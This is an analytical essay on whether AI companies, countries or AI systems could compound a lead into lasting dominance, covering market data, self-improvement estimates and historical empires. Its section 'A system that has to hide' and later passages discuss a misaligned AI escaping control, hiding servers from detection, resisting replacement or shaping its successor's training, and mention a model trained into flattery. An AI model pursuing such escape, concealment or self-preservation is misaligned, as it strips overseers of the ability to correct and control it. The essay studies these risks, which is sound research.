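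Accelerating growth can delay resistance even when nobody hides anything. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of 2, the follower starts with 40 percent of the total. Its share falls by only half a percentage point in the first period, but by 5 points in the fifteenth. Suppose the follower's share is also its chance of winning a war, the prize is again 80, and the leader can offer the follower up to 4 per period. The follower then has no reason to fight until it is about to lose more than 5 points in one period. By then, its chance of winning is just under 20 percent.

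A shift can also be too fast for anyone to respond. Powell's declining state attacks because it sees the change coming and still has a good chance of winning. If its chance of winning fell from 60 percent to almost nothing before it noticed, it would have no reason to attack.

### The limits of empire

Successful conquest can produce new enemies. As an empire absorbs its neighbors, it meets peoples who had played no part in the earlier conflict, and its pressure gives them a reason to organize. Assyria dominated the ancient Middle East in the seventh century BC, but fell to an alliance of the Babylonians, whom it had ruled, and the Medes from the highlands to its east. Russia and the United States later entered European politics from outside and helped stop states that threatened to dominate the continent.

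Distance limited empires too. Troops and messages moved slowly, so control was weaker far from the capital, and people with a strong local identity were likely to rebel. Even Rome never controlled the Picts in Scotland or the Parthian Empire in the east. The British Empire, the largest in history, covered about a quarter of the world's land at its height around 1920, but most of it was independent fifty years later.

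Political advantage can amplify itself until one state has defeated every rival within reach, and the resulting system of rule can last much longer than the rulers who created it. The state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC and unified China. Its dynasty collapsed within about 15 years, but later dynasties revived the empire, which lasted with interruptions until 1912. It is hard to tell from history how much chance had to do with who won.

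No power has ever controlled the whole world, but this record is only partly reassuring about AI. Distance created several obstacles that stopped earlier empires, and it matters much less to a system that can communicate almost instantly and run copies of itself on several continents. Outsiders also saved some conquered peoples, and a power that reached everywhere would leave no outsiders to do so.

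## Competition among AI companies since 2022

For its first year, the market for AI language models seemed likely to stay with its early leader, OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. In September 2023 the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra wrote that OpenAI had a clear technical lead and most of the customers. A little over a year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they counted 16 laboratories whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

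The best models had also become hard to tell apart. In a ranking based on users' choices between pairs of answers, OpenAI's top model had a 55 percent chance of beating Google's. The ranking may understate real differences, though, because by its scores the same OpenAI model had only about a 71 percent chance of beating the original GPT-4, which was then 20 months old.

### The case for concentration

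Korinek and Vipra doubted that this competition would last. In the published version of their paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), they warn that the market could become a natural monopoly, which a single company can supply more cheaply than two. If training a model costs a fixed $1 billion and each answer costs one cent, one company can supply 100 billion answers for $2 billion. Two companies that each train a model and split the customers would spend $3 billion to supply the same number.

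Data could add a second advantage, through a feedback loop like the one in Google's search business. If people's conversations with a model help its developer improve it enough, the market may tip toward a single company. According to *AI monopolies*, a summary of the research in Economic Policy, AI companies will also have growing reasons to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. A company that owned a scarce input could refuse to sell it to rivals.

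Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, turned the data argument into a model with a threshold. A company's stock of useful data, D, grows with the use of its AI, Q, and loses value as people start asking different things:

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Zhang and Zhang simulated four companies, one of which started with 10 percent more data. The outcome depended on η/μ, where η is the useful data a company gets from each unit of use and μ is the share of its data that goes stale each year. When this ratio was below about 1.5, the advantage faded and the companies ended up level. Above that, the leader eventually took the whole market.

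Nobody has measured which side of the threshold the real industry is on. Zhang and Zhang chose their standard value for η/μ, 1.2, because it lies below the threshold. Their formula for the threshold also doesn't give 1.5. In the formula, the market tips if the product of three factors is greater than 0.6, the strength of the forces that pull the companies back together. The factors are the ratio of the data a company gains to the data it loses, customers' sensitivity to quality (about 1.9), and the effect of data on quality (about 0.85). In a steady state a company gains as much data as it loses, so the ratio is 1 whatever η/μ is. The product is then about 1.6, so by the formula the market should tip even where it was stable in the simulations.

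Other simulations in the same paper suggest that leadership is fragile. A leader that stopped investing in research lost nearly all its customers within three years. A company that raised its research spending by half took almost the whole market within five years, even with η/μ at 1.2. In this model, a leader stays ahead mainly by continuing to outspend its rivals, and its old stock of data protects it little.

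### Catching up cheaply

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the whole comparison with railroads and social networks. They argue first that training costs are small relative to the market. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train and its successor GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. In the example above, a second company adds $1 billion to the industry's costs. That raises them by 50 percent if they would otherwise total $2 billion, but by only 5 percent if they would otherwise total $20 billion.

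However, the price of one training run leaves out failed experiments and researchers' pay. The leading companies were also losing a lot of money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mostly to investment in growth.

Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that a company can match the best model cheaply if it is willing to wait. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model much better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million. Critics pointed out that this figure excluded the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excluded its research too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods without repeating the work. They also cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching the ability of a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years.

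A slightly worse model also costs much less to train, because performance improves slowly as computing power increases. If a model's error rate is proportional to its training computing power raised to the power −0.1, a rival trained with a tenth of the computing power makes only 26 percent more errors.

Those errors matter more when a task has many steps and any mistake is fatal. If the leader's model fails at 1 percent of steps and the rival's at 1.26 percent, most people who ask a single question will not notice the difference. But on a 100-step task where any mistake is fatal, the leader's model succeeds 37 percent of the time and the rival's 28 percent. Zhang and Zhang make a similar assumption about the whole economy, that small technical gains produce large increases in value. Cheap imitation would then restrain the leader less than Goldstein and Salib suppose, especially as AI systems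 take on longer tasks.

### Does user data still matter?

Goldstein and Salib's third argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies have relied heavily on this method since late 2024. It requires many difficult problems and a way to check the answers, both of which a company can create without customers. Data from users can even do harm, as in April 2025, when OpenAI found that training on users' preferences had made one of its models flatter people.

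Zhang and Zhang draw nearly the opposite conclusion, expecting human feedback and artificially generated training data to raise η and push the industry toward monopoly. But generated data strengthens the loop only if companies with more customers can generate more of it. If a company's engineers can write the training problems themselves, market share makes no difference. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again if, for example, a model had to learn an electrician's job by watching and directing a person at work.

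The industry's record so far supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. OpenAI had by far the most users in 2023, so it should have had the strongest feedback loop from user data. Yet more than a dozen laboratories built models better than GPT-4 within 20 months, whereas no company caught up with Google like this in internet search.

Revenue from customers can also pay for hardware and researchers, whether or not the customers' data is useful. Competition weakens this second feedback loop by keeping prices low. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra cited observers who thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

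Such low prices are hard to interpret, because we would expect them both in a market that will stay competitive and in a natural monopoly before the weaker companies run out of money. If prices cover only the cost of running models, nobody recovers the cost of training them, and companies will keep training new ones only while investors are willing to pay. Goldstein and Salib imagine four huge AI companies surviving on profit margins of 1 percent, which would require investors to fund expensive research for very small returns.

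### Who has led since 2023

The best evidence on how often the leaders change comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. It measures use in tokens, or short pieces of text. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the most popular model usually stayed on top for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. In December, the ten leading models accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none had existed in February.

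Individual uses of AI were more concentrated among a few suppliers than the market as a whole. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal suppliers. Demirer and his coauthors calculated values between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and nearly 8,000 for translation. A company can therefore dominate one use while another company leads overall. But the leaders in individual uses also changed. Programmers preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released a fast, cheap coding model in August 2025.

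Prices fell quickly as the leaders changed. Within two years, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much to use. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. The 2026 journal version of the study confirms both figures.

Open-weight models did not at first win most of the market, despite their low prices. Their share on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Customers may have worried about privacy and support, or performance tests may have missed ways in which closed models were better.

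By the summer of 2026 open-weight models had overtaken closed ones. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, put the open-weight share at 69 percent in June. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most used models in July were all Chinese and open-weight. Customers' 2025 preference for closed models, even at a higher price, had weakened within months.

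Token share is a poor measure of spending, however. If open-weight models account for 69 percent of tokens but cost a tenth as much per token as closed models, they receive only about 18 percent of the spending.

OpenRouter's data also overstate how easily AI customers switch models. Developers who use the marketplace can change models without rewriting the code that connects to each company, and it can send requests to another model automatically. Its customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and most people who use ChatGPT have never heard of it. A bank with a long contract and its own security checks would find switching much harder.

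Broader measures show a slower decline in the leader's position. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's share of the market for running language models fell from 65 percent in early 2023 to 34 percent in early 2026. The market's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, which is equivalent to going from about two companies of equal size to about five. The paper classes the market as moderately concentrated, but it uses an old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, which American regulators have lowered to 1,800. By the newer threshold, the market is still highly concentrated.

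Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, found in 2026 that ChatGPT accounted for less than half of consumers' use of AI assistants. OpenAI still led in revenue in March 2026. The Information, cited by Goldstein and Salib, reported that OpenAI's sales exceeded $25 billion a year and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. The company's early lead has shrunk by all these measures, but it has not disappeared, as OpenAI still had a third of the market after three years.

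### Changing models without changing companies

Demirer and his coauthors also studied companies that buy AI through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent two years later. Most of these companies still put more than 90 percent of their use on a single model, so they seem to have been trying out the others.

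This is only weak evidence of loyalty. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, and the study counted a customer of two OpenAI models as using several. A company that uses one model for everything may also switch to another the following month. The study did not measure the cost of switching.

The launch of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 suggests that customers can be more loyal to a company than to a model. On OpenRouter, use of the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of other companies' models hardly changed. Turnover among models therefore overstates turnover among companies. Procter & Gamble similarly kept its customers when Tide overtook its older detergent.

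Switching could become harder, because an AI system that has spent a year learning a company's files and routines would be more difficult to replace than one that answers separate questions. Easy switching in 2025 is therefore not a reliable guide to a market in which AI systems do most of a company's office work.

### Chips and cloud computing

AI companies depend on suppliers that are much harder to replace than a language model. Akimitsu (2026), in *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*, compared several stages of the industry on the same concentration index. The last column gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same value:

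| Stage | Largest share | Index | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use on OpenRouter | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Cloud computing is only slightly more concentrated than the market for AI models, at least by this measure, but chipmaking is far more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC does nearly all the packaging that joins processors to their memory. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of the processors that run AI.

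These figures describe one point in time, so they don't directly show how long the suppliers will stay dominant. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's own chips already challenge Nvidia, which had a near-monopoly in AI processors. ASML's position looks firmer because no other company makes such a machine.

A supplier that accounts for a small share of a product's cost can still stop its production. China produces about 99 percent of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in some chips. Even a large increase in gallium's price would barely change the price of those chips, but manufacturers can't make them without it. China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

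An AI company's dependence on suppliers of chips and electricity limits how far a lead can compound on its own. However good its models are, the company can't grow faster than its supplies allow, and a government that controls one of the suppliers can cut it off. A leader could also use this dependence to stay ahead, by buying up suppliers' output for years in advance or persuading a government to keep chips from its rivals.

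The companies that build AI models are also concentrated in China and the United States. Of the 164 leading models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 and American ones 68. Most other countries can therefore become dependent on two governments even when many companies compete.

### Leads that the public cannot see

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a useful measure of how quickly other developers can catch up with the leaders. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from test scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

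These lags are short by the standards of most industries, but their importance depends on the speed of progress. If abilities double every six months, a model that is three months ahead is 1.4 times as capable. If AI sped up AI research enough to cut the doubling time to one month, a model with the same lead would be eight times as capable.

The calculations also include only models that outsiders can test. In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. If a company's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, a competitor that seems three months behind is actually nine months behind, unless it also has a stronger unreleased model. Since both leading companies reportedly have such models, the report is not evidence that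 either is far ahead of the other.

Keeping a model private can both hide a company's lead and lengthen it. Competitors can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, but this is hard to do if they can't query the larger model. They can still hire the leader's staff or steal its files. Customers and investors normally push a company to release its best work, but a company with enough money could resist that pressure and use its strongest model for research or trading. Its market share would then be a poor measure of its lead.

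### A company's position and its AI's power

Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do any mental work, the market for AI would be the whole economy, and a company that dominated it would have political influence as well as money. In their account, this power belongs to whoever controls the AI. A misaligned system would benefit from its developer's success only if it could use the developer's money, hardware or access to customers for its own purposes.

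Market share would still help such a system, because more copies of it would be running in more places. But its position could be much less secure than the company's. Anthropic kept its customers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work. A company that led for twenty years might replace its AI dozens of times. Those replacements would not protect anyone if each new system had the same unintended goals, or if the old one could influence how the company trained its successor.

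The developer of an open-weight AI model may earn very little from it, because other businesses can run the same model and charge less. By late 2025, more than 20 businesses were offering some of the popular open-weight models. The developer also can't recall copies of the model, so a misaligned one would go on running on other people's computers even if the developer went bankrupt.

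## Would an AI system's power grow faster than its rivals'?

An AI system can copy itself completely and very quickly, which no company or ruler can do, but each copy needs hardware. Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $20,000 and each copy earns $1,000 a month after paying for electricity. Twenty copies together then earn enough each month to buy hardware for one more, so the number of copies grows by 5 percent a month, or about 80 percent a year.

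That is fast, but it doesn't favor the leader. A rival with an equally good system and a tenth as many copies also grows by 5 percent a month. The growth exponent here is 1, and a lead widens in relative terms only when the exponent is above 1. In practice it would probably be below 1, because the copies would take the best-paid work first, and anyone who wants a large share of the world's chips has to pay more for each one.

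Research into better AI is worth more to a leader, because an improvement to the software helps every copy at once. A discovery that makes each copy 10 percent more productive is worth $1.2 million a year to the owner of 1,000 copies and $1.2 billion to the owner of a million. The discovery costs both owners the same, so the larger one can profit from research that would lose the smaller one money. The improved AI can also do some of the next round of research.

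### When research speeds itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the research loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without extra researchers or chips. They measure software efficiency, A, by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. A rise in A makes AI more capable and so more useful for research, but it also uses up the easier discoveries. In a simplified notation, the growth exponent for A is

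p = a + b·c

Here a is the percentage change in yearly progress in A that a 1 percent rise in A causes directly. The same rise also makes AI c percent more capable, and each percent of extra capability adds b percent to yearly progress. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1. If a is 0.4 and b·c is 0.3, then p is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by about 19 percent. If b·c is 0.8 instead, p is 1.2, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15 percent.

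Cunningham and his coauthors estimate that p passes 1 if a gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive for each of those 16 points. That is below the threshold, so the economists concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

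The engineers probably overestimated their own gains, so the true average may be lower than 9 percent. But the average doesn't show whether the rate has changed recently. Gains of 1 percent a point for the first eight points and nearly 18 percent a point for the last eight would also produce a fourfold gain over 16 points, and in that case the loop would already have passed the threshold.

A more direct measurement followed in November. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training hardware did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent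 of it to help from AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated from these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. They now expect an AI system that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

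The estimate of a doubling is rough. Lorica notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the estimate.

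Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A 1.7-fold speed-up doesn't establish that it will compound. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast and then helped no further, Anthropic would make 17 months' worth of progress every ten months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

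Several things could slow the loop. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, AI that does all their other work instantly can only double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

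Even a self-sustaining loop of improvement could be narrow. AI might become much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing faster code, and improve more slowly at negotiating or running a factory. Its developer would then pull far ahead of its rivals on tests without gaining power at the same rate.

### Outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson applies the compounding argument to whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, building more factories doesn't produce more workers to run them. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could invest its output in more labor as well as more machines. Doubling both would double output, which makes the exponent 1. The larger economy would also discover better technology, which would push the exponent above 1. The largest economy would then grow fastest and could eventually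 produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

Davidson considers four objections, beginning with trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other three-quarters traded freely with each other, they would act as one economy three times as large, which at a p of 2 would initially grow three times as fast. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He thinks an AI leader could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent. But a leader can also be overtaken, as Britain was after Germany and the United States adopted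 its methods.

The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Without trade, the United States would have to reinvent ASML's machines before it could produce advanced chips. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually. The first reply depends on the break hurting both sides about equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else's fell from 40 to 25, the leader would have 44 percent of the total and would no longer be on course to outgrow the others.

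Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of technology to others, the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. AI companies will want to sell to German manufacturers, for example, because Germany has the factories and skilled workers, and the new robots will then be there too. A government could ban such sales, but its own companies would lose money and fight the ban. Davidson therefore thinks a leader would need a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself, perhaps by an alliance against authoritarian countries or by a small group that had seized power.

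Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, thinks this overestimates how much the leader's technology would spread to rivals, because people copy at human speed. If engineers need six months to take a product apart and build their own version, and the leader is advancing at 100 times the normal rate, their copy will be 50 years of normal progress behind when it is ready. Leaks should also become rarer once AI systems replace human staff, because no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy can get a job in the laboratory.

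Davidson answered that most diffusion comes from products and publications rather than spies, and that followers will use AI to copy faster too. Their disagreement is largely about how good the followers' AI will be. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly three months behind the best closed ones. If progress were 100 times faster than normal, a three-month lag would equal 25 years of ordinary progress, but at the doubled speed that METR estimated, it would equal only six months. Leaks also continue. Kokotajlo and his coauthors expect China could probably steal the method for training an AI that replaces human researchers, if an American company developed one soon.

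The last of the four objections is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could hold the bloc together. Copies of one AI system would have even less to fear from each other if they all wanted the same outcome, but copies that each wanted money for their own projects would have the same problem as people.

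A company is a closer parallel to an AI system than a country is, and Davidson thinks one company could outgrow the world but probably won't. Suppose a company had the only advanced AI and $1 trillion of machines and factories, against $400 trillion elsewhere. To overtake everyone in the nine months before a competitor caught up, it would have to double that capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates one doubling a year for the period just after AI matches human abilities, which would bring the company to only $1.7 trillion. He later raised his estimate of the chance that a company could outgrow the world, because one whose AI had improved itself rapidly might build much faster.

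### The giant firms that never arrived

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares such forecasts with Marx and Engels' prediction that capitalism would end with a few huge firms running everything. Many people found this plausible, but it didn't happen. Hanson attributes this to the choice every company faces between making something itself and buying it. A company does better to make what it must coordinate closely with its other work, or what it can't easily specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He sees the same mistake in the idea of a single AI system that does everything, when many specialized services from competing suppliers could do the same work.

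The failed forecast was wrong more about how far concentration would go than about its direction, since the share of American business assets and sales held by the largest firms rose for a century. AI changes both sides of Hanson's comparison. It could make contracts cheaper to write and enforce, which would favor many small suppliers, but it could also make large organizations work better. In Williamson's model of hierarchy, if AI copies carried out 99 percent of their instructions instead of 90 percent, the share of the head's intention that survives six levels would rise from 53 percent to 94 percent.

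Hanson's critics also doubt that companies can divide AI work neatly. In language and vision, one large trained system has repeatedly beaten a set of specialized parts. But thousands of competing companies may use copies of the same model for opposite purposes, and those copies form one power only if they cooperate with each other against their users' wishes.

### A system that has to hide

Unlike countries and companies, which grow in the open, a misaligned system that had escaped its developer's control would have to grow in secret, at least at first. Expanding a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge, is much harder than starting one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside leading AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

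A hidden AI system would have trouble getting money early on. AI companies pay for most of their expansion with investors' money rather than their own revenue. A hidden system can't legally own anything or sell shares, so it would have to reinvest what it earns or steals. It would also lose any assets held in someone's name if that person decided to keep them.

Hiding also becomes harder as a system grows. Suppose each hidden server has a 1 percent chance of attracting attention in a given month, and that finding one exposes them all. A system with 10 servers has a 90 percent chance of going undetected that month, one with 100 has a 37 percent chance, and one with 1,000 has almost no chance. The system could separate its servers so that one discovery didn't reveal the rest, but people who found one would start looking for others, and the separated copies would have more trouble working together.

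The system would presumably take the easiest gains first, such as idle servers and poorly guarded accounts. Each further gain would require more effort and carry more risk than the last, so the system's growth exponent could be well below 1 even if its developer's was above 1.

A high exponent would also hurt a small escaped system, because it favors whoever is already large. If p is 2 and the developer has 100 times as much hardware as the escaped system, the developer's percentage growth rate is 100 times as high. The escaped system would keep falling further behind unless it had some other advantage, such as software that its developer lacked.

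An AI system would also depend on people, at least until robots could build power stations and chip factories without them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adds that people who discovered a hostile system could use other AI systems against it. Even weaker systems would narrow the gap in ability between people and the hostile system, and if there were several powerful systems, people could side with some of them against the others. Rival systems might instead join the hostile one, but only if they could trust it to share what it won.

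These limits matter much less to a misaligned system that stays inside its developer and behaves well. It has to hide its goals but not its hardware, which the company buys lawfully, and it can benefit from all of the company's growth. But the company decides how to use the hardware, and a faster research loop would bring the system's replacement sooner. To benefit from the growth, the system would have to influence its successor's training or take control before it is replaced.

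### From useful power to total power

Each of these routes also requires a system that keeps seeking more power. The usual reason to expect this is that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals, that those agents will probably pursue it, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

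Some researchers have tried to support the stronger claims with mathematics. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that most ways of assigning value to outcomes favor keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can choose between two other outcomes. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in a random order, the best one is in the room two times out of three.

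Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a random rearrangement of them, and that developers don't choose values at random. He also imagines replacing shutdown with a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If there were eight of them, the best of the ten outcomes would be among them 80 percent of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. Replying that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same means giving up the number of states as a guide to what agents want. Even if the theorem shows that agents avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that they would take over the world to do so.

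These are good objections to the theorem, but his positive evidence is weaker. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the problem, but it is weaker evidence of what a model does when it is working unsupervised and has something to gain. METR's finding suggests that some agents already have a motive to evade control on a small scale, though that is still very far from a plan to rule the world.

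Compounding also requires patience, since a system has to give up some of what it wants now to have more later. Bales contrasts a trading system that aims to give good advice on one trade within the next minute with one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods. Only the second would have a reason to make an investment that doubles every year, and it would keep reinvesting for as long as it could. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop goals of the second kind.

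He also denies that more power for AI automatically means less power for people. Someone who cures cancer becomes richer and leaves others better off. A powerful system might gain more from trading with people than from fighting them, because force invites retaliation. It would have the most reason to control people in a middle period, when it was strong enough to do so but still needed their labor or feared their resistance. A much stronger system might have little to gain from controlling people, though it could still harm them by taking land and energy they need.

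People could also lose their influence while remaining comfortable. If the world's output grew a thousandfold and people received 1 percent of it, they would be ten times richer than before, but AI systems would decide how to use the other 99 percent. Bales calls this loss of influence over civilization disenfranchisement, and he thinks it is much more likely if the systems' goals require most of the world's resources.

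## Would an AI system escape the causes of decline?

Companies and rulers fall partly because people age, forget, resign and disagree. An AI system doesn't age, and anyone with enough disk space can store an exact copy of it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the constant upheaval of the past may therefore be a poor guide to the period after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles into one slot.

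Most of MacAskill's scenarios concern people who use obedient AI to stay in power. A misaligned system could use many of the same methods, though some would be harder for it. The evidence in both cases is mostly argument about machines that don't exist yet. Holden Karnofsky finds it plausible that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he names this claim as a weak point of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

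### Death and succession

Death removes even the most secure ruler, and the successor often wants something different. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely. Copies of it could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and none of them would have aged.

A ruling group could also hand the job of ruling to an AI system. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to 2022. They use "lock-in" to mean a moment after which far fewer outcomes remain likely, a broader meaning than high switching costs. In MacAskill's summary, the group would write a constitution, train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, make the army and police obey that AGI, and store copies of the AGI in several places. As the working copies learned and changed, the group could reload the original to check that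 the working copies still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

Storing copies at many sites protects an AI system very well against accidents. If each of ten sites independently has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed in a given century, the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten trillion. But identical copies share their flaws. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds a trick that disables every copy, adding another hundred sites won't reduce that chance.

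The check against the original has other weaknesses. The original has no information about events after its training, so it would need a lot of explanation before it could judge new kinds of cases, as Madison would before ruling on a case about the internet. Working copies that had become much more capable might mislead the original. If they controlled the computers, they might also stop running the check.

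Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality doesn't produce stable goals. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and software changes all the time without dying. He is right that a long life isn't enough. But his examples lack the safeguard that Finnveden and his coauthors rely on, because no company can bring back its founders exactly as they were at the start and have them inspect the current management.

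### Reluctance to build a successor

An AI system has no sales of film or large disk drives to protect, but a better AI system could make it obsolete. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many systems would have good reason not to build a better one, because the successor might have different goals and would be more capable of pursuing them.

However, training can produce goals that merely correlated with the reward. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then tested the AI with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless. The same kind of thing could happen when an AI system trains its own successor.

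Salib expects a system of roughly human ability to recognize this danger before it knows how to prevent it. Such a system would put off improving itself until it could reliably pass on its goals. Waiting would be safe if it had no rivals. But if a leader twice as capable as its rival stopped improving while the rival improved by 10 percent a month, the rival would overtake it in the eighth month. Salib thinks AI systems might agree among themselves to hold back, since research in game theory suggests that they could cooperate more easily than people can. However, the people in charge of a rival system might not let it hold back.

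A leading AI system could put off the dilemma by making more exact copies of itself or by running on faster chips, since neither requires new training. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but it might require a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice.

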